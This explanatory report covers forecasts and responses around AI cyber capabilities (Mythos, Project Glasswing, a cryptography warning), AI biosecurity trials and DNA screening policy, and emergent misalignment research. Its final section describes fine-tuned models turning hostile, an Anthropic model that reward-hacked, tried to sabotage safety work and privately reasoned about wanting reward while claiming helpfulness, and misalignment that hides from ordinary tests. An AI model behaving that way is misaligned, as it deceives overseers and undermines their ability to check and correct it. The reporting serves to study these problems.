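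There is less evidence of surprise, but it is credible. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the Trump White House's AI plan, told The Hill (2026) that some officials had predicted in the summer of 2025 that AI progress would level off. He said the administration "was not prepared to deal with this". On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called in the heads of Wall Street firms to discuss the danger.

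It is less clear that the same people were both warned and surprised. "US officials" covers thousands of people, and nobody has published a list of who attended Anthropic's briefings. The security agencies may have understood the warning while economic and political officials heard it late or didn't believe it. According to GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?*, the White House published a plan for light regulation of AI on 20 March. That was probably after Anthropic's first warnings.

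Either way, a month was too short to do much about the flaws themselves. The warnings that gave useful lead time were the NCSC's public forecast, 11 months before Mythos, and the espionage campaign, five months before it.

### What governments did with the lead time

The weaknesses were known. IAPS cited a 2024 survey of 150 organisations that run industrial equipment, in which only 15% installed security fixes at least once a month. Nearly half blamed a shortage of staff or expertise, and about as many feared having to stop operations.

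The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US agency that helps such organisations, had lost more than a third of its workforce in the year before Mythos, and President Trump had proposed cutting its budget by up to $707 million more. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that two weeks after the announcement CISA still had no access to Mythos, although the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks and protects codes for the US government, was using it. IAPS adds that the public databases of software flaws had funding trouble, and that the main US law on sharing information about cyber threats was due to expire in September 2026.

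There was no new law either. On the first day of his second term, Trump had cancelled President Biden's order on AI safety testing, and weeks later Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", as Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports. After Mythos arrived, Vance was alarmed, on a call with the heads of AI companies, about attacks on small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, according to SarkariForms' *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*, a repost of a Wall Street Journal report.

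The White House then improvised its rules. It opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access from about 50 companies to 120, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. As Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* points out, it had no legal power to block a model and no set threshold for doing so. On 12 June, days after releasing two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic withdrew them because the Commerce Department had ordered it to cut off foreign users. Amazon's chief executive had told officials the day before that people might be able to bypass the models' safeguards, according to Uren (2026).

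Government systems were vulnerable too, though the most dramatic account is third-hand. According to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, Senator Mark Warner said a general had reported that within hours Mythos broke into almost all of the classified systems it was tested on. Capacity repeats a milder account that a source gave the Associated Press, in which Mythos found certain weaknesses within hours but did not necessarily exploit them that fast.

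Britain did better at measurement. Its AI Security Institute had spent three years building progressively harder tests, and already had one that could show what was new about Mythos. The Bank of England was soon arranging an emergency briefing for bank chiefs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Amodei meets Wiles and Bessent at the White House*.

For the United States this looks like a response failure, though what arrived was a capability rather than a disaster. The NCSC's forecast was public and specific enough to justify faster patching and more help for weak organisations, and 11 months was long enough to start. The officials who cut CISA may not have read the British forecast, but they did not need it to know of the threat, because by November 2025 an American company had publicly reported that AI was running most of an espionage campaign.

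### Project Glasswing

No government had a plan, so Anthropic improvised one, called Project Glasswing. It gave organisations that build or maintain important software early access to Mythos, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. Anthropic offered $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations.

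Finding flaws proved easier than fixing them. By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and which volunteers often maintain. It had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had fixed 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

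In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) checked the project's public records after nearly five months. The records listed fixes for 202 of 26,153 findings, or 0.8%. This percentage is a little unfair because people had not yet checked most of the findings. Maintainers had fixed about 9% of the roughly 2,300 that Anthropic had reported and not withdrawn. Garrity's other complaints are stronger. Claude had rated 91.5% of a set of flaws as serious, while the maintainers agreed on only 51.3%, and Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes while its ledger listed 202. Garrity works for a company that sells information about software flaws, but anyone can check these numbers.

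Anthropic expected to confirm nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source software from the scans it had done by May. Even at the higher figure of 421 fixes in five months, fixing them all would take almost four years.

The security expert Bruce Schneier goes further in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, where he calls the project a "fantastic PR move", objects that Anthropic withholds the details, and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. The AI Security Institute's tests show that Mythos was better at carrying out attacks, which is a different skill. The evidence comparing models at finding flaws comes mainly from Anthropic and its partners. Mozilla, for instance, fixed 271 flaws found with Mythos in one version of the Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous model.

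Others object to a company choosing who gets protection. Some open-source developers wanted Anthropic to release Mythos so that every defender could use it. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune it was striking how much everyone depended on a few private actors "who aren't accountable to the public". IAPS noted that the first partners seemed to include no major makers of industrial control equipment. Anthropic partly addressed this on 2 June by adding about 150 organisations, including some in power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

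In the same announcement, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. About three months later, on 1 September, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached the "critical" cybersecurity threshold, and it initially limited the model's most powerful abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Glasswing therefore gave defenders about five months before a second company announced a comparable model, which was enough time to find the flaws but not to fix most of them.

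### The cryptography warning of December 2026

Later in 2026 the AI companies found a problem in *cryptography*, the mathematics that keeps data secret and proves who sent it. Banks, websites and governments all use the same few cryptographic methods, so nobody can fix the problem one program at a time. An early sign became public on 28 July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Mythos had weakened one proposed method and found a better attack on a reduced version of a common one. Neither result affected any system in use.

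The more serious warnings were private. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the NSA since the summer that their models were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The administration asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did.

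On 2 December the NSA publicly urged organisations to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. On the same day it joined other agencies in saying that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that the two messages confused even security experts and that Bitcoin plunged.

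Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the official US post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. The companies are keeping their methods and the exact dates of discovery secret.

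This warning had an important advantage over the one about Mythos because it came with a safeguard that already existed. The post-quantum standards were developed to prepare for quantum computers, whose arrival date is very uncertain, and they turned out to protect against AI as well. A safeguard that works against several threats depends less on correctly predicting when any one of them will arrive.

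The secrecy may have kept useful hints from attackers, and VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. But each month of it also left organisations that had not heard with one month less to prepare. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years sooner than they had intended. A hospital or bank that learned of the problem on 2 December is starting months after them, probably with fewer people to do the work.

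## Forecasts of AI-assisted biological risk that missed in both directions

Many biosecurity researchers worry that a chatbot could coach somebody with little training through making a dangerous virus. No such attack is known, so nobody can score forecasts of one as strictly as the NCSC's forecasts of hacking. Researchers have instead measured two things that would come before an attack: how well AI models answer written questions about laboratory work, and how much they help beginners in a real laboratory. Models matched experts on a difficult test years sooner than most forecasters expected, but they gave beginners much less practical help than predicted.

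### The virology test

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 *superforecasters*, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. They asked respondents how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put the probability at 0.3%.

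The participants then considered thirteen scenarios for what AI might be able to do. In one, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The median expert's estimate for that scenario was 1.5%.

The test has 322 questions, with pictures, about virology experiments that have gone wrong. Götting and colleagues published it in April 2025 and found that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%. The forecasting team then compared o3 with the five teams and found that it already matched the best one. Only months earlier, most participants had predicted that this would happen after 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. They were off by about five years or more.

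A little arithmetic shows whether the risk estimates fit together. Let q be the chance that AI matches the best team by early 2026, the date used in the scenario, and let r be the risk of an epidemic in 2028 if it does not. Then:

0.3% = q × 1.5% + (1 − q) × r

Since r cannot be below zero, q cannot be above 20%. Group medians need not fit this formula exactly, but one would expect a low q from people who thought the result was years away. Once o3 matched the team, q was 1, and the same people should have raised their estimate for 2028 to about 1.5%.

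A later survey suggests that forecasters did not raise their estimate to 1.5% after o3's result. Some months after that result, the Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists almost the same question. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that their median answer was again 0.3%. This was a different group from the original 68, and some may not have heard about o3. The new question also counted outbreaks that cost at least $1 trillion, but the gap between 0.3% and 1.5% is still large. Perhaps an AI that equals the best virologists sounds more alarming as a hypothetical than as an actual test score. If so, the 1.5% was too high an estimate of what passing the test would mean.

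### Beginners at the bench

In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site ran the largest trial so far of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory biology (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the best language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' filters for dangerous requests turned off.

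The participants had a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received training only in safety and in using language models, and had to find their own methods. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a type of virus used in gene therapy. Together, these tasks resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was the share of participants who completed all three.

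Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues asked their 77 forecasters to predict them:

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters' median forecast | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, though the groups were small and the differences could be due to chance. Perhaps people who have done this work for years forget how hard it was to learn. Hong and colleagues had also been too optimistic when they planned the trial, assuming that 18.8% of participants would succeed without language models and 40.4% with them.

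### What the trial can show

The trial is good evidence that very few beginners could do this work in eight weeks, with or without the AI of mid-2025. If the true success rate with language models had been 27%, about 21 of the 77 people would have finished. Only four did, and chance can't plausibly explain a difference that large.

The trial is much weaker evidence about whether the models helped. With so few successes, the 95% range for the ratio between the two groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut a beginner's chances by three-quarters or more than doubled them. The forecasters had expected a ratio of 27 to 12, or 2.25, which is within that range. They were clearly wrong about how many people would finish, but the trial doesn't show whether they were wrong about how much AI multiplies a beginner's chances. Hong and colleagues calculated that a trial of this size had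 only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with language models and 55.3% without, and the first group succeeded about six days sooner. Of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by more of the people with language models than of those without. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical one by a factor of about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the preregistered main result.

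The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and never asked participants to combine the tasks into one project. It was harder in others, because an attacker might have more than eight weeks, some training, or better models. Two of the funders, the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body of AI developers) and Sentinel Bio (which funds biosecurity work), each had a representative on the advisory board, but neither had authority over the design.

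### Why the test score came first

In the virology test, an expert has already noticed the problem, described it in the right terms and supplied the relevant picture, so the model only has to answer. A beginner using the model would have to do the expert's part, then judge whether the answer is right and carry it out by hand. The test therefore measures only one step, and a beginner may fail at any of the others.

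Several of the trial's findings fit this explanation. In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong answers, and beginners could not tell which ones were wrong. People with language models ordered their first materials sooner than people without them, but were no more likely to order the right ones. Four in ten of them never uploaded a picture, although the models could interpret pictures. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, probably because some skills are easier to copy from a video than from a description.

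Between the second and eighth weeks, participants who had language models came to think them less helpful, while those without them grew more convinced that the models would have helped. The forecasters were in much the same position as the participants without models, because they too had to guess how much the models would help.

The chain of tasks also explains why a real improvement in one of them did not raise the final figure. Someone who grows cells well but then fails to assemble the DNA still counts as a failure. Beginners get better at lab work only with practice, whereas written test scores can jump whenever a developer releases a better model.

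Newer studies have mostly tested people on written tasks. In 2026 Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave beginners eight sets of biology questions and found that those with language models were about four times as accurate as those without. The models alone did even better, so the beginners were making the models' answers worse. When Anthropic had PhD-level biologists write plans for a biological catastrophe, they scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone, though no plan was fully workable. A smaller laboratory study with ten beginners, published in December 2025, also found a slight benefit that could have been due to chance.

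Nobody seems to have published a repeat of Active Site's trial with 2026 models, or any laboratory trial with people who already have some training. The lack of a trial with trained people may matter more. They can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, so AI would probably make them dangerous before it made beginners dangerous.

Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to predict the results of a repeat study. The median forecast for the group with language models was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts lay between 6% and 7.5%, which is remarkably close agreement given that one more successful participant would have raised the 2025 result by 1.3 percentage points. The forecasters may have overcorrected, having just learned that they had expected too much from the 2025 models. Their earlier error was a weak reason to expect so little from better models.

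The forecasters' estimates of the overall danger changed little. After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Such a small change was reasonable, because the forecast also covered laboratory accidents and attacks by experts, which a trial of beginners doesn't test.

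Events may never show who was right. If the yearly risk is 0.3%, the chance of five years without such an epidemic is 98.5%, and if it is 1.5%, about 93%. Five years without one would therefore barely favour the lower estimate. A government that waits for events to test these forecasts will learn almost nothing until the epidemic happens.

### The safeguards that forecasters trusted

In the 2025 study, Williams, Righetti and colleagues asked the experts to imagine that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. The median estimate of the yearly risk was then 1.25%. It fell to 0.4%, close to the original 0.3%, when the experts assumed that two kinds of safeguard were also in place. The first would require AI developers to keep their most capable models closed, so that nobody could download and alter them, and to protect them against prompts designed to get around their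 restrictions. The second was a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders and customers.

The experts thought that the safeguards together would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added. These numbers are opinions, and nobody has measured the effect. They also don't show how much of the reduction would come from each safeguard.

Like post-quantum cryptography, DNA screening is useful no matter when AI becomes dangerous. Laboratories can order DNA from companies or make it with a *benchtop synthesiser*, a machine about the size of a large printer. Screening means comparing each requested sequence with a list of dangerous ones and checking that the customer has a legitimate reason for the request. This works the same way whether the buyer got help from an AI model, a textbook or nobody.

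The cost-loss rule gives a rough estimate of what screening is worth. If a large outbreak would cause a loss of $1 trillion, the amount in Parry and colleagues' question, and has a 0.2% chance of happening each year, their lower figure, the expected loss is $2 billion a year. Screening that prevented a tenth of that would be worth up to $200 million a year, without counting deaths. The disappointing trial result therefore did little to weaken the case for screening.

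### Where mandatory screening stands in late 2026

The need for nucleic acid screening was clear long before people worried about chatbots. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) begins its history in 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Private groups wrote screening software for voluntary use in the mid-2000s. The paper describes American practice since then as "a progression of reactive steps".

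AI prompted the first attempt to make screening a condition of federal funding. On 29 April 2024, the White House published OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* and presented it as a way to manage the risks of AI. From 26 April 2025, federally funded researchers would probably have to check that their suppliers complied with it, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*.

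Nine days after that date, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework. They missed the order's August 2025 deadline. In September 2026, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a web page from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, still listed the new version as forthcoming.

The White House issued the replacement policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The initiative is a nonprofit that also works on biological threats. The policy will not take full effect until October 2027, about two and a half years after the original start date.

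The new policy is stronger than the old framework, under which suppliers largely vouched for their own compliance. Recipients of federal life sciences funding may now buy synthetic DNA and the benchtop machines that make it only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has checked, verify their customers and report suspicious orders. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred from federal grants for up to five years.

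Its main weakness is that it does not bind laboratories, companies and individuals who take no federal money. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), which is based on a story in the journal *Science*, reports reactions from biosecurity experts. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much work so quickly. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that screening is only one tool, and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

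Only Congress can cover the whole American market. A bill in each chamber would do so, but neither has passed. The House bill was introduced on 31 August 2026 and is still in committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Bills not enacted by the time this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them.

According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June 2026 asking for mandatory screening, as did leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA. Industry opposition therefore can't explain the delay. Careful suppliers have a commercial reason to want a law, because they compete with firms that don't pay for screening.

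The European Union is at an earlier stage, and no EU-wide duty to screen appears to be in force. The European Commission included screening in its December 2025 proposal for a Biotech Act, according to ARI (2026), an American advocacy group. National ministers agreed on a directive in the package in June 2026, according to the headline of Euronews' *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive* (2026). Politicians and companies were still debating the Act in July, according to The Munich Eye's *EU Faces Scrutiny Over Biotech Competitiveness Measures*.

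Britain published guidance on screening nucleic acid synthesis in October 2024, but suppliers are not required to follow it, and there is no sign that a mandatory rule has taken effect. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists Britain among places with efforts parallel to America's. Hopkins suggests that American rules could spread screening abroad anyway, because foreign suppliers will want to keep selling to American laboratories.

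The American government accepted the warning, set itself a deadline and missed it by more than a year, although an earlier version of the safeguard was already written. It is too early to call this delay a response failure, because the event that screening is meant to prevent has not happened and the lead time has not run out. If someone causes an outbreak with DNA that the delayed rules would have stopped, the first three questions will be easy to answer.

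Supporters of screening expect the work to take years. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a goal of having more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers by 2030. Meeting that goal would have been roughly in time for the AI that forecasters expected in the 2030s, but about five years late if o3's score had translated directly into help for attackers.

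### OpenAI's decision to act before it had proof

On 18 June 2025, OpenAI announced that it expected its coming models to reach the "High" level in biology, a capability threshold in its safety framework, and it acted on this forecast within a month. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) defines a High model as one that could give meaningful help to beginners with basic relevant training, "enabling them to create biological or chemical threats". The company had promised not to release such a model until it was confident that it had reduced the risk enough.

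OpenAI's forecast gave no probability or exact date, but it was specific enough to act on, and OpenAI controlled the safeguards. It had already put early versions of them on o3, which it still rated below High. The company was training models to withhold detailed laboratory help from the public, running software that blocked suspicious answers, sending some cases to human reviewers, and paying experts to try to defeat the whole system.

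ChatGPT agent, released 29 days later on 17 July, was the first model to get the High treatment. It could browse the web and run programs on a user's behalf. OpenAI admits in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a beginner cause severe biological harm. It applied the High safeguards anyway, and Anthropic had taken a similar precaution with one of its own models in May.

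ChatGPT agent's test results were mixed. It did no better than earlier models on a set of virology questions. It beat them at finding errors in published methods, but did not beat the typical PhD scientist. It correctly answered four of ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature, while o3 averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts thought it could save trained researchers days of work. They also thought that an inexperienced user would still need practical skill and judgement, and that the model's mistakes could set back even somebody with some experience by months. Active Site's trial, already under way, later found much the same problem.

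OpenAI reasoned that its previous models had been "on the cusp" of High and that each new one was slightly better. A company that checks only whether the latest improvement is large can cross a threshold without noticing, because a series of small improvements can add up to a crossing. OpenAI avoided this by treating the threshold as crossed while the evidence was still unclear.

OpenAI applied safeguards to ChatGPT Agent before anyone had shown that the model was dangerous. Developers normally wait for that evidence before paying for safeguards. Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) reports that Keren Gu, a safety researcher at the company, acknowledged that OpenAI had acted without it. NTI recommended the same approach to other developers.

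The trial's results came out in February 2026, seven months after the launch. They showed no clear evidence that language models help beginners, but the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the odds. If OpenAI had waited for the results, it might have decided that it needed no safeguards.

The trial is weak evidence that OpenAI raised a false alarm, because the company had never claimed that ChatGPT agent was over the threshold and the trial did not test that product. OpenAI's decision also has to be judged by what people believed in July 2025. Hong and colleagues had just planned their trial on the assumption that AI would more than double beginners' success. Under the cost-loss rule, even a small chance of a very large loss justified safeguards whose main drawback was that the model would refuse some legitimate questions from biologists.

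This was an easier test of OpenAI's caution than the GPT-6.1 Astra decision a year later, because the company could add the safeguards and still launch the product. A comparison with the US government should allow for that. OpenAI was changing its own software, while officials had to write rules for a whole market, although the officials started with a finished framework.

OpenAI was still treating its new models as High in August 2026, according to its *GPT-5.6 August update*. As the company pointed out in June 2025, its safeguards protect only its own products. Anyone can download an open model, and removing its safeguards takes little money or skill. The experts who expected safeguards to reduce the risk to 0.4% had assumed that the most capable models would stay closed. Once someone has downloaded a model, DNA screening is the main safeguard left from their scenario.

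## Emergent misalignment, a result researchers did not expect

The biosecurity forecasters knew what they were looking for, but hardly any AI researcher had thought to look for the result that Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported in February 2025. The team gave the model behind ChatGPT extra training in writing computer code with security flaws. Afterwards, it praised Nazis and suggested that a user who was fed up with her husband hire a hitman.

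They used the term *emergent misalignment* to mean that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. The experiment harmed nobody, but it is useful here because the team checked before publishing whether other researchers would have expected the result.

### The experiment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, which means they gave the finished model further training on a small set of examples. In each of the 6,000 examples, a user asks for help with a programming task and gets code with a security flaw and no warning about it. After this training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as the researchers had intended.

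The team then asked the fine-tuned model eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for agreement with human values. The team ignored incoherent answers and counted scores below 30 as misaligned. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original model never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models showed almost no effect.

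Three comparisons narrowed down the cause:

- Models that learned from similar examples with secure code did not become misaligned.
- *Jailbroken* models, which the team had trained to comply with harmful requests, did comply with them but showed no similar hostility in other answers. The insecure-code models were the other way round: they usually still refused harmful requests, but gave harmful answers to innocent questions.
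- When the examples contained the same insecure code but the user had asked for it, for instance for a computer security class, the effect mostly disappeared.

The third comparison is the most revealing because the code was identical. Betley and colleagues concluded that the apparent intention behind the code matters more than the code. A malicious assistant would slip a flaw into a beginner's program, but a helpful one might well write the same flaw for a student who wanted an example.

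The exact percentages are less reliable than the comparisons. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the percentages depend on the judge, the cut-off score and the questions. *Position* (2026), a critique of this line of research, describes fine-tuning models on two sets of odd but harmless preferences, after which 5.9% and 4.5% of their coherent answers counted as misaligned. A rate of a few per cent is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned malice, but the gap between 20% and zero in GPT-4o is much harder to dismiss.

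### What the survey of researchers can prove

The team found the effect by accident. *On Emergent Misalignment*, by thezvi, quotes Betley's account. The insecure-code models came from an earlier project on whether models can describe their own learned behaviour. The researchers also asked these models whether they were aligned with human values. The models rated themselves lower than expected, so the team checked whether the ratings were right.

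Before releasing the paper, the team showed other researchers a long list of possible results and asked how surprising each would be. The list mixed the real results with other plausible ones. According to Evans, the researchers found the real ones highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

The respondents did not know which results were real, so hindsight bias could not affect their ratings, and they could not flatter the team by acting surprised. The survey was also a fairly generous test of foresight, because respondents only had to recognise a result on a list as likely, while a forecaster has to think of it unprompted.

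The survey became useful within days. When a commenter told Evans that the result seemed straightforward, Evans replied that researchers who had not seen it did not expect it. thezvi thinks most of the people who said they had expected it were misremembering what they used to believe, which would be hard to argue from memory alone.

The survey's weakness is its size. In the podcast interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, from 80,000 Hours, Evans calls it "a little survey", and the announcement that thezvi quotes gives neither the number of respondents nor their ratings. A small survey can show that surprise was common, but it can't show that nobody expected the result. If one researcher in twenty would have predicted it, a survey of twenty people would include none of them 36% of the time. "Highly surprising" is also vague. It could mean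 that a respondent would have given the result a 1% chance or a 15% chance, and those may call for different decisions under the cost-loss rule.

### Had anyone forecast it?

The supplement to the Nature paper says that, as far as its authors know, nobody had predicted this behaviour. A single dated forecast from before the result would be stronger evidence that it was not a surprise than any number of surveys, and there are a few candidates for such a forecast.

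One of the journal's referees pointed to a 2024 study by Andy Arditi and colleagues, which found that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses harmful requests. In *Peer Review File*, the referee argues that it is therefore no surprise if a narrow dataset removes refusals in general. Betley and colleagues replied that their models had not simply stopped refusing, and that they behaved quite differently from the jailbroken models, which had. This reply is convincing, because someone who had read the 2024 study carefully would have predicted the behavior of the jailbroken models but not that of the models that praised Hitler. Another referee called the jump from insecure code to misanthropy "very surprising".

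The *Waluigi effect*, an idea that circulated online from 2023, comes closer to what happened. The idea, named after a villainous double in Nintendo's Mario games, is that training a chatbot to play a good character also makes the opposite character easier to bring out. This describes the result quite well, but it does not imply that a few thousand lines of bad code would be enough. It also does not easily explain why Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment in a model that had never been trained as an assistant (although they had to disguise their questions as programming tasks to test it).

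Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic had also reported in 2024 that models trained on mild forms of cheating, such as flattery, occasionally went on to tamper with their own reward. This was evidence that bad behaviour spreads, and it would have justified checking for worse cheating after any training that rewarded cheating. But it gave no reason to expect that training a model on bad code would change its answers about marriage or boredom.

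Some researchers had said for years that training would generalise in strange ways nobody could predict. They were right, but their prediction was no more specific than the NCSC's warning of technical surprise.

None of these was specific enough to count as a forecast of emergent misalignment, so the whole field failed to foresee it. This is the clearest failure of foresight among these cases. That judgment applies only up to February 2025, because from then on every developer that fine-tuned a model had a published warning.

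### Four months to an explanation, nine to a realistic test

On 18 June 2025, less than four months after the discovery, OpenAI published an explanation, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization*, which compares the behaviour to a change of *persona*, the type of character that a model imitates. The full results are in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used a tool that separates a model's internal activity into *features*, many of which people can interpret. Training on insecure code strengthened a feature they called the "toxic persona", which then became active on questions unrelated to code. Strengthening such features made a normal model misaligned, and weakening them made a misaligned model behave better.

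Evans offers a plausible reason why a model's whole character would change. The text that models first learn from has plenty of characters who are bad in general, but hardly any who are honest and kind except when writing Python code. It may be easier for training to produce the first kind of character than the second. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They searched a million web documents for text connected with the features that drive misalignment, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

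The OpenAI work also suggested remedies. A few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore a misaligned model's good behaviour. Mixing harmless examples into the training data also helped prevent misalignment. Insecure code caused misalignment only when it made up at least 75% of the examples, but for bad medical advice 25% was enough.

In November 2025, nine months after the discovery, Anthropic addressed the objection that nobody deliberately trains a commercial model to write insecure code. Its researchers trained a Claude model on programming tasks in a way close to the company's normal process, but some of the tasks had loopholes. The model learned to cheat on them, which is ordinary reward hacking, and then developed other faults that nobody had trained into it. 80,000 Hours reports that when the researchers had it work on a real safety project, it tried to sabotage the work. When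 asked about its goals, it sometimes reasoned privately that it only wanted reward, then answered that it wanted to be helpful.

Anthropic's most surprising remedy was *inoculation prompting*, telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting. The model still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The security class in the original experiment had worked the same way, though Betley and colleagues had included it as a comparison to help understand the problem, not as a remedy.

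Researchers responded to emergent misalignment faster than Congress responded to deepfakes, which took seven years, but passing a law is a different kind of job. Sycophancy is a fairer comparison. Researchers had a test and a simple remedy for it by 2023, so the laboratory work was about as quick as it was for emergent misalignment. Getting the test into OpenAI's release process took longer.

It is harder to tell how quickly the remedies for emergent misalignment reached commercial training. OpenAI has tried rewarding good traits in the hope that they will generalize as bad ones do, and it reports that its models' scores on such traits rose substantially between April 2025 and April 2026. That is encouraging, but the models changed in many other ways that year, so the rewards may not have caused the rise.

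### Remedies that hide the problem

Evans's group later found that the usual remedies can fail to remove all of the misalignment. Mixing in harmless data, retraining afterwards and inoculation prompting all produced models that looked almost fully aligned on basic questions. But when a question resembled the original bad training examples, the bad behaviour came back.

In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on recipes that were normal, except that those with fish or seafood included something poisonous. The model recommended freelancing when asked how to make money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo from ships when asked how to do so in the maritime industry.

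An ordinary safety test could easily miss this. Suppose one test question in a thousand mentions the sea, and the model gives a harmful answer to a fifth of those. Testers would need about 15,000 questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer. A company can run that many automatically, but one harmful answer in 15,000 is easy to dismiss as a fluke.

Intervening earlier in training has not solved the problem either. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports on models whose developers had altered the first and largest stage of training to encourage good behaviour. All four models in the study still became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three bad datasets.

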